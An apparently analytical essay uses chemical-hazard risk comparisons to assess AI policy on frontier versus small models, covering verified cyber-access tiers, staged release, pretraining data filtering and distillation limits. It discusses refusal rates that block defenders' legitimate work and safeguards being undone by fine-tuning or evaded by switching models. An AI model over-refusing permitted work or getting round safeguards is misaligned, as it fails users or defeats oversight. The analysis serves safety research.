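The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* defines expected loss as the expected frequency of an accident multiplied by its consequences. Worst-case loss is the most harm one accident could do, however unlikely.

An invented example shows how the two can point in opposite directions. One large chemical site has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people. The alternative is ten small sites, where an accident would kill 5. If each small site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, the expected deaths per year are

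$$\text{large site: } \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 100 = 0.01 \qquad\qquad \text{small sites: } 10 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 5 = 0.05$$

The small sites cause five times as many deaths on average, but their worst accident kills 5 people instead of 100. The result depends on how accident-prone they are:

| Yearly chance of an accident at each small site | Expected deaths per year, all ten sites | Compared with the large site |
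|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | Five times as many |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 | The same |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 | Half as many |

The small sites break even at twice the large site's accident rate because they put only 50 people at risk in total, not 100.

Accident records are a poor guide to the large site's risk. The site has a 99% chance of going a century without an accident, but a site ten times as dangerous would still have a 90% chance. The ten small sites, at 1 in 1,000 a year each, have a 63% chance of at least one accident over the same century. People therefore learn about frequent small harms from experience, but have to estimate the risk of a rare disaster in other ways.

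### Curves of frequency against deaths

Safety engineers show both kinds of loss on an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people against *N*. For the example, with the small sites at 1 in 1,000, the curves have these heights:

| Deaths in one accident | Large site | Ten small sites together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more, up to 5 or more | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
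| 6 or more, up to 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 101 or more | 0 | 0 |

The small sites' curve starts higher but ends at fewer deaths. Adding up a curve's height at every whole number of deaths gives the expected number of deaths. This is 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 for the large site and 5 × 1/100 = 0.05 for the small ones.

A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) bases its limit on the risk from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers had judged that risk just tolerable after improvements. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

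To extend this limit to other numbers of deaths, a regulator has to decide how much worse a large accident is than several small ones. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed that the permitted frequency falls tenfold when deaths rise tenfold. On that assumption, the large site in the example is exactly on the limit, and each small site is within its limit of 1 in 500. Together, the ten small sites have an accident about once in 100 years, five times as often as the limit allows. But HSE's criterion applies to a single industrial activity, so if the sites had different owners, each could pass even though the group exceeds the limit.

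The Danish Environmental Protection Agency reports a much stricter rule as the emerging European consensus. The rule permits accidents that kill one person at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, and the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. The limit is then 1 in 25,000 a year for 5 deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100. The accident frequency at each small site is 25 times its limit, and at the large site it is 1,000 times the limit.

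The choice between these rules is partly a value judgement, and HSE has supported both in its guidance. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that decisions should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". In the withdrawn guidance, HSE preferred expected deaths, because recent research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents. HSE also says that planning for the worst case can mean spending heavily on unrealistic scenarios, while weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk.

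Both approaches can also leave out who bears the risk. If the same people are always within reach of an accident, each of the 100 people near the large site has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by one each year, which is HSE's upper limit for members of the public. Each of the 50 people near the small sites has a 1 in 1,000 chance, ten times that limit.

### The case for smaller targets

The sociologist Charles Perrow is the best-known advocate of dividing hazards. Before writing *The Next Catastrophe*, he argued that complex systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody expects. If so, protection will sometimes fail too, and the damage will depend largely on the size of the hazard. The book therefore recommends making targets smaller instead of relying only on guarding them. Smaller targets are also less attractive to terrorists, so dividing a hazard could reduce both the frequency of attacks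 and the harm from each one.

The chlorine industry accepts part of this reasoning. According to Euro Chlor's *chlorine storage and transport info sheet* (2026), the risk of keeping chlorine under pressure increases with the amount stored, and for safety, technical and financial reasons the industry does not favour large-scale storage. Location also matters. A column in Communications of the ACM describes a large propane tank farm in St. Louis that barely escaped a massive explosion in the Mississippi flood of 1993. The column also criticises the storage of huge quantities of diesel in city buildings full of telecommunications equipment, and recommends smaller stores further away.

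### Accidents at small sites and on the way to them

Dividing a stock of hazardous chemicals among small sites helps less if those sites manage it badly. In *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007) analysed five years of accident reports from US sites that held such chemicals above EPA's threshold quantities. Fewer than 3% of sites with under 10 employees had an accident in that period, compared with nearly 30% of sites with 1,000.

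Per worker, however, small sites have more accidents. If 1,000 people worked at 125 sites with eight employees each, and each site had a 3% chance of an accident over five years, almost four sites would have one on average. A single site with 1,000 employees would have about a 30% chance. Staff numbers are a rough measure of hazard, though, since a farm supplier can store a lot of ammonia with very few employees.

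The share of sites that had accidents also rose with the hazard on site, from under 4% of the least hazardous to about 40% of those scoring 50 to 150 on the researchers' scale. This supports Perrow less than it seems to, because the scale mostly reflects how many chemicals a site has. Doubling the stock of one chemical adds only one point, so a score of 50 could mean ten chemicals, each at 32 times its threshold. The finding therefore gives more support to the idea that complicated sites have more accidents than to the idea that a large tank is more likely to leak than a small one.

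Small companies have particular difficulties with safety. Sato, Shimada and Itagaki (2025) report that assessing the risk of unintended chemical reactions takes extensive knowledge of the process, which is a challenge for small and medium-sized firms. In *Simplified Procedures and Workers' Involvement*, Bragatto, Agnello and colleagues (2014) warn that safety systems designed for major companies may not suit small ones, and they developed simpler procedures for Italy's metal-plating industry. Neither study measures how many more accidents result. In the Polish study mentioned earlier, sites outside the Seveso rules had an accident index 2.5 times higher. At that ratio, the ten small sites in the example would cause 0.0125 expected deaths a year, slightly more than the large site, but the Polish figure is too uncertain to establish which would cause more.

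Smaller stocks also need more frequent deliveries, and the shipments that supply them can be large. Chlorine producers can't store their product economically, according to the National Academies, so they ship it straight to customers who keep little of it on site. American railways carried about 3.24 million tons of chlorine in 2007, enough to fill 36,000 of the largest tank cars. Each holds 90 tons, or 72 times the amount at which EPA's rules begin to apply to a fixed site. The campaign group Greenpeace complains that companies often leave such cars unattended.

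Smaller deliveries do not necessarily increase the expected harm. Suppose a site uses *U* tons a year in deliveries of *q* tons, each delivery has a chance *c* of an accident, and an accident does harm *h* for each ton on board. The expected harm is

$$\frac{U}{q} \times c \times hq = Uch$$

Smaller deliveries mean more accidents but less harm in each, so the delivery size cancels out. In practice, frequent small deliveries are probably somewhat worse on average, because a lorry crash can kill people whatever the lorry is carrying and every delivery is another chance for someone to connect a hose badly. Greenpeace reports that some bleach plants have avoided the problem by operating without bulk storage or transport of chlorine gas.

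### Dividing a tank and copying a model

Dividing 100 tons of chlorine among ten sites doesn't change the total amount, but copying a small model to ten laptops produces ten models, each as capable as the original.

A shift to small models also leaves the frontier model as dangerous as it was. Perrow's case for dividing a chemical stock into smaller stores depends on emptying the large tank. Stricter refusals leave the frontier model in place, so the worst case remains possible if someone gets around them. A limit that prevents the model from being built removes that possibility. Perrow's comparison therefore suits limits on training better than limits on use.

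TU Delft's *Safety Standards* has an example that fits the spread of copies more closely. A technical fault gives each car a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident every year. With 1,000 cars on the road, the fault causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year, but with 10 million it causes 100. The risk to each driver is the same either way. Similarly, a model that is reasonably safe for any one user could do a lot of harm in total if enough people use it.

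This comparison overstates the danger if it counts copies instead of people. Every additional car can crash, but most copies of a model belong to people who will never misuse it, and a second copy doesn't make a fraudster twice as dangerous. Expected harm depends on how many misusers gain something they could not already get, so another download of a model that already has millions may add none.

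### When many copies fail together

Dividing a hazardous stock among several sites limits the worst case only if the sites are unlikely to fail together. Copies of a model are identical files, so a prompt that gets past one copy's refusals will usually work on the others, and a mistake one copy makes on a certain kind of document will recur wherever people use the model to process such documents.

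Suppose 1,000 companies use the same small model to check invoices, and each company has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs $10,000.

| | Separate causes | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Typical year | About 10 companies fail | No company fails |
| Bad year | 20 or more fail, about once in 300 years | All 1,000 fail, once in 100 years |
| Loss in the bad year | About $200,000 | $10 million |

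The average is the same, but a shared fault turns many small hazards into one large one. According to the trade magazine Control Global, Perrow made a similar point about ordinary software by comparing the world's reliance on Microsoft Windows to dependence on a single crop that one blight could destroy.

Real copies vary more than this example assumes. People compress and fine-tune downloaded models in different ways, and Kaya's experiments showed that even rounding errors can change how a model responds to harmful requests. Some of this variety prevents shared failures, but it also makes each copy harder to test. Like identical copies, a hosted model exposes all its users to the same faults, but its operator can correct a fault for all of them at once.

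### Harms that add up

Ten chlorine tanks that burst side by side release as much gas as one tank ten times the size, but the abilities of small models don't add up this way. If a task includes a step that a small model cannot do, running 10,000 copies of it will rarely help. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, 10,000 attempts have only about a 1% chance of even one success. Dividing a job among many copies does not remove its hardest step, though it can speed up a large job whose parts are all within the model's ability, such as searching a program for simple flaws.

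Each successful scam does harm on its own. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 fraudsters each use a small model to steal an extra $2,000 a year, and that a frontier model creates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack costing $100 billion. The fraud costs $20 million a year and the attack has an expected cost of $10 million a year. A government that compared only expected costs would deal with the fraud first, but one that cared most about avoiding a national emergency would start with the frontier model.

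Small models can already produce fake voices and persuasive messages, but the best evidence that AI can carry out long cyberattacks comes from much larger models. If limits on frontier models push people to small ones, this is therefore more likely to add common harms than to recreate the worst case, at least until small models catch up. Specialised biological models are an exception to watch, because they are small but might contribute to large-scale harm.

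### One service to watch, steal or shut down

A central service is easier to monitor than thousands of local copies, but its users depend on a single organisation. When the US government's order took effect in June 2026, every customer of Fable 5 lost access at once. Someone who had downloaded an open-weight model would have kept it. Dispersal therefore benefits even people who have no interest in avoiding oversight. Perrow's worry about concentrated corporate power and infrastructure is similar.

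Theft is the more serious danger for the worst case, because a thief gets the model without the service's monitoring. Let *t* be the chance that someone steals the model and *m*, as before, the share of potential harm that safeguards prevent. If theft makes all of the potential harm possible, the expected share that gets through is

$$(1 - t)(1 - m) + t$$

If safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, a 1% chance of theft raises the expected share of harm that still occurs only from 10% to 10.9%. If they prevent 99%, the same chance of theft almost doubles that share, from 1% to 2%. Security against theft therefore matters more as the other safeguards improve. The assumption about theft is pessimistic, since a thief might share the model with only a few people.

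### Why training is easier to restrict than use

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Perrow's. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments should keep AI hardware concentrated because a few large data centres are easier to track. Perrow worries about how much damage a concentrated target could suffer or cause, while Barnett asks whether anyone could still control the technology after it had spread.

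Barnett focuses on training mainly because it takes far more hardware than running a model does. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. The 100,000 chips that trained one model could therefore run it on 12,500 separate eight-chip servers. To prevent the training, an inspector has to find one enormous installation. To prevent the model's use, the inspector might have to find every one of those servers, or laptops if the model is small.

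A trained model is also hard to get rid of. Barnett points out that the parameters of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and that ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. A chemical inspector can watch workers empty a tank, but a developer that deleted every copy of a model might be unable to prove it to another government. Barnett calls the public release of a dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse.

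The plan that Barnett discusses would ban training above a compute threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as factories produce them. People could go on using existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous. If a dangerous enough model did exist, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it, which Barnett expects to be far more costly and perhaps impossible.

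This advantage of restricting training may not last. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A consumer graphics card that performs 100 trillion useful operations a second would complete about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 times as many. Better methods would close that gap in about nine and a half years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster rate. Barnett therefore also wants restrictions on some AI research, but acknowledges that they would be difficult to enforce and verify.

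The paper analyzes possible futures and doesn't measure how well such controls work. It focuses on models that could cause a catastrophe, help build another model that would, or be modified to do either. This definition is so broad that governments might disagree about whether a model meets it, and Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are. The argument for acting early is strongest for people who give great weight to the worst outcome. Judging by expected loss would also require counting the benefits lost if governments stop a model that would have been safe.

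For the displacement argument, whether a limit applies to training or use matters more than whether it applies to large or small models. Restricting the use of an existing frontier model can send people to alternatives that nobody monitors. If a limit prevents a model from being trained, people can't leave it for an alternative or distil it, but the limit does not affect small models they have already downloaded.

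## Measures that reach small models

Besides limiting frontier models, governments and developers can give people less reason to switch away from frontier models, restore some oversight of the models they switch to, or reduce the harm a small model can do. Each measure weakens at least one premise of the displacement argument, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Verified access for security work

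Developers that offer verified access relax a model's refusals for people whose identity and work they have checked. This weakens the first two premises, that restrictions make frontier models less useful and that people leave as a result. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August 2026 many cyber defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models.

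PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added tiers later. The programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, and is meant for work such as incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained to refuse less, for people who build and test exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack.

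| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because the model still refuses, even without the filters. The test leaves out the routine defensive work that Blue is for, so Blue may still be useful there. But a researcher who needs a working exploit has to get access to Red or use another model.

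Individuals need a paid plan, a hardware security key and a successful identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes government ID. The programme isn't available in every region, and support staff can't overturn a failed check. OpenAI also admits that a fault in its verification process led it to remove some Blue users' access, and it asked them to reapply. Even so, the programme is large. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* mentions thousands of defenders and 2,000 approved organisations.

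Anthropic has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes as follows.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Two weeks |
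| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | None |

Individuals must show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic keeps data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse, except organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models. It warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, and that users may still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

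A product engineer's blog post, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), shows how these conditions can drive someone away. Claude Code had found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, but the safeguards stopped it during the repair. The engineer objected to waiting days for approval, handing over a passport and losing any data-retention exemption, and fixed the flaw with open-weight models hosted in the EU, such as GLM-5.3. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave a target of seven business days, since cut to two for this tier. Anthropic also says that patching known issues shouldn't require the programme at all, so the block was probably a mistake. The post describes one person's experience, and the replacement was again a large model.

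Two days is also too long to wait in an emergency. Hugging Face's attacker spread through its servers over a weekend, so a company attacked that quickly would need approval before the attack begins. Small firms may do better by buying a security product from an approved company. OpenAI lets partners build Daybreak models into their products, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. Anthropic allows this only if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

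Verified access mostly helps legitimate users. It doesn't affect the inequality behind the fifth premise, which covers only misusers, unless a misuser passes the checks or steals an approved account. It lets defenders keep their best tools while the developer continues to monitor their use. The drawbacks are lost privacy, administrative work, and the exclusion of people whose region or employer doesn't qualify.

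### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to selected users before everyone else. OpenAI did this when it delayed Astra, a hosted model that had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability in testing. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Axios reported that Z.ai held back the model's parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious.

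Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used or changed GLM-5.3 once the parameters were public. A delay therefore weakens the fourth premise, that small models can do serious harm, only while it lasts, and only if no other developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. The burden of a delay is small, however, and developers could delay small models too.

### *Deep Ignorance*

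Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its parameters, where a user can recover it with a little fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without that knowledge would be harder to misuse. If so, developers could weaken the fourth premise before releasing a model.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model's training data was unfiltered. For the others, software searched every document for terms common in papers on weapons-related biology and flagged those with enough of these terms to need a closer look. More than 90% of documents were not flagged. A small classifier could then select which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed them all, about 8.4% of documents in the main training phase.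 Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

To measure the effect, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons research but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no measurable loss of general ability.

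Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. This durability is useful in small models, which people often adapt for harmless purposes.

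Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. A filtered model given the abstract of a relevant paper could answer questions about it well. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the documents could read them without a model, so the model may add little help.

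Filtering also appears to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made their models easier to manipulate. Filtering is therefore more promising for biology than for fraud or persuasion, where a small model only needs to write fluently and the evidence of harm is already stronger.

The experiment was also limited because its models were weaker than commercial ones of the same size, had no training as chatbots, and answered only multiple-choice questions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that retraining them would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. Getting that data may be the main obstacle. The test questions and papers used in *Deep Ignorance* cost more than $200,000 to produce,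 and a truly dangerous collection could be harder to assemble. But if one person retrained a model and published it, anyone could download it.

### Filtering works less well in smaller models

Later experiments suggest that filtering has less effect as models shrink, whether it removes individual tokens or whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical material, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing tokens did less damage to related subjects, such as biology, than removing whole documents. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, it did as well as one trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

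Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in specialised protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They removed viral proteins from the training data, much as the developers of Evo 2 left out some viruses. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. On the hardest measure, this cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. By the same conversion from operations to dollars, it cost about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and at most 13 cents for the two smallest. Someone would still need the viral data, but many protein sequences are public.

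Actively training a model away from a subject may add protection. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) filtered out medical documents and then, once every 50 training steps, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of them. The table shows how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical articles.

| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
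|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

The twentyfold increase is from a tiny starting point. Retraining the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, by the formula *C* ≈ 6*PD*. A consumer graphics card doing 100 trillion useful operations a second would need about two minutes, compared with six seconds after filtering alone. These times probably understate the protection, since even after much longer retraining the model still did worse on medical questions than one with filtering alone. None of these experiments used a model of 8 to 30 billion parameters, a range that includes the most capable small models, but the trend suggests that filtering would work better at that size.

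Filtering could also be combined with verified access. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with small removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language. During training, text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module but updated the rest of the model only some of the time. Deleting a module removed much of the model's ability in that subject, and in a limited retraining test the removal held up about as well as filtering. The researchers studied how the method scales on models of up to 5 billion parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposed a similar approach but tested it only on models of 64 and 254 million parameters. After a single training run with either method, a developer could publish a version without the dangerous ability and host the full version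 for verified users.

Developers who distil small models also have to consider what knowledge the teacher model passes on. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed some of a teacher's knowledge and then distilled the teacher into a new model. The new model performed like one trained only on harmless data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, however, the experiment tested models of at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of retraining.

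### Duties on download sites, hosts and device makers

A government could also put duties on the businesses between a model's developer and its users. Such duties would weaken the third premise, that small models get less oversight, but there is little evidence on how well they would work.

A download site could require publishers to say how they tested a model, and remove versions advertised as never refusing requests. That would put off some casual users. But a 4-bit model with 30 billion parameters is a file of about 15 GB, which people can easily share elsewhere, and no site could thoroughly test two million models. Removal would also hurt defenders, who sometimes need a model that won't refuse. A requirement that is easier to meet would be to publish download counts for each compressed version before and after a frontier restriction, which would help researchers measure how much use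 shifts to small models.

Third-party hosts are easier to regulate because they process requests on their own machines. A law could require hosts that sell access to models they run to identify business customers, keep logs for a limited time and respond to reports of misuse. These duties would work best for large open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which few people can run at home. Users can avoid a host's checks on a small model by running it on a laptop, so strict duties on hosts could cause the displacement they were meant to address.

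Laws could require phone and laptop makers to test the models they build in and supply safety updates. Extending these duties to models that users install would mean controlling what software people run, which would seriously harm privacy and disrupt ordinary work. Limiting the hardware wouldn't help much either. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri estimates the computing needs of five ordinary tasks, including transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures. Each needed more computing than any fraud or disinformation campaign he modelled, so a limit tight enough to stop those campaigns would also stop legitimate work.

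Servers accidentally left open are a better target. A small share of the exposed Ollama servers accounted for most sightings, and internet providers could warn those servers' owners without restricting anyone's choice of model.

### Limits on distillation without permission

If developers couldn't copy frontier models' answers, small models might improve more slowly, which would also weaken the fourth premise. A bill in the US House of Representatives, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), targets such copying. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) explains that the Secretary of State would assess which entities had extracted abilities from models without permission. A government committee would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that imposes licensing requirements.

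Hansen, writing in a student political magazine, argues that the bill would give American developers more time for safety testing because Chinese competitors would catch up more slowly. She concedes that offenders could open new accounts. DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 training samples show how hard they might be to spot. If a developer wanted that many answers from someone else's model and spread the questions over 100 accounts for 30 days, each account would ask about 267 a day:

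$$\frac{800{,}000}{100 \times 30} \approx 267$$

A busy programmer's coding agent could easily send as many. Discarding bad answers would raise the number, but so would adding accounts lower it.

The bill would also miss much of the distillation that produces small models. Meta used its own Muse Spark to teach Muse Glimmer, and DeepSeek used its own R1 to teach its student models, so neither needed anyone else's permission. The bill could slow a company that depends on answers from a competitor's model, but it wouldn't affect models already available for download.

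Limits on distillation could burden research too. Academics train small models on larger models' answers to study how abilities and refusals carry over. If distilling "without permission" means distilling in any way a company's terms of service forbid, the company can decide which studies are allowed. Sanctions on named foreign companies wouldn't directly punish a university, so the burden is more likely to come from developers who respond by limiting bulk queries or hiding their models' reasoning. A research exemption would help, but if it let researchers publish the answers they collected, anyone could train on them.

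### Protection outside the model

Some protections work no matter which model an attacker used. They weaken the fourth premise even for a local model that nobody monitors.

A bank can delay an unusual payment, and a company can require staff to call back on a known number before sending money. Both measures can stop a scam that uses a cloned voice even if no one detects that the voice is fake, but they slow payments. Puri also discusses watermarks, hidden signals that could warn people they are hearing a synthetic voice, but a fraudster with a local model can choose one that doesn't add them. Content filters can miss the script for a telephone scam because it may look much like ordinary telemarketing.

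For cyberattacks, the equivalent is to fix software before attackers find the flaws. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 component, which together could corrupt memory and break out of one of V8's protective layers. OpenAI told Google privately, and Google issued a fix. In the core of a popular operating system, the model also found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of a machine. This is direct evidence that restricted models can help defenders, but someone has to write and install every fix, and Puri warns that many firms lack the money and staff to do so.

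Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check the customer's identity. These checks can catch a buyer whether their advice came from a frontier model, a small model or a textbook. But a buyer may find a company that doesn't screen, and a newly designed sequence may not resemble any known dangerous one. Defence is also harder in biology than in computing, because even with better AI models, a government may need far longer to make and distribute a vaccine than an attacker needs to design a pathogen.

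### Using the capability lag to prepare

All these protections take time to put in place. Toner's "adaptation buffer", the period before a dangerous ability becomes widely available, could provide that time. Developers would test frontier models for the ability, warn defenders and give them access to the restricted model first. Defenders would then fix what they could before cheaper models gained the ability. OpenAI also justifies Daybreak by saying that the window for defenders is narrowing.

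Recent events give a rough idea of how long the buffer can be. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and GLM-5.3, which built exploits almost as often, was available to download about five months later. The value of those months depends on how quickly defenders work. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines get a fix in every period of length *h*, the share protected after time *t* is

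$$1 - 2^{-t/h}$$

The table applies this to two illustrative speeds.

| Time for half of machines to get the fix | Protected after two weeks | After five months | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, as with regularly updated software | 28% | 97% | Over 99% |
| One year, as with equipment that owners rarely update | 3% | 25% | 50% |

A delay like Z.ai's does little on its own in either case. A five-month buffer is enough for software that updates quickly, but it leaves three quarters of the equipment that updates more slowly exposed. Defenders would have to start fixing that equipment before any model had the ability, or disconnect what they couldn't fix.

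The length of the buffer also depends on which models count. Large open-weight models have already ended the buffer for much exploit building, but small models may not match GLM-5.3 until between late 2026 and the end of 2027. Small models can already produce convincing fake voices, so banks and companies have no buffer left there. Defenders probably have more time in biology, because small models are still weak on rare knowledge, but expanding DNA screening and vaccine production also takes longer than installing a software update.
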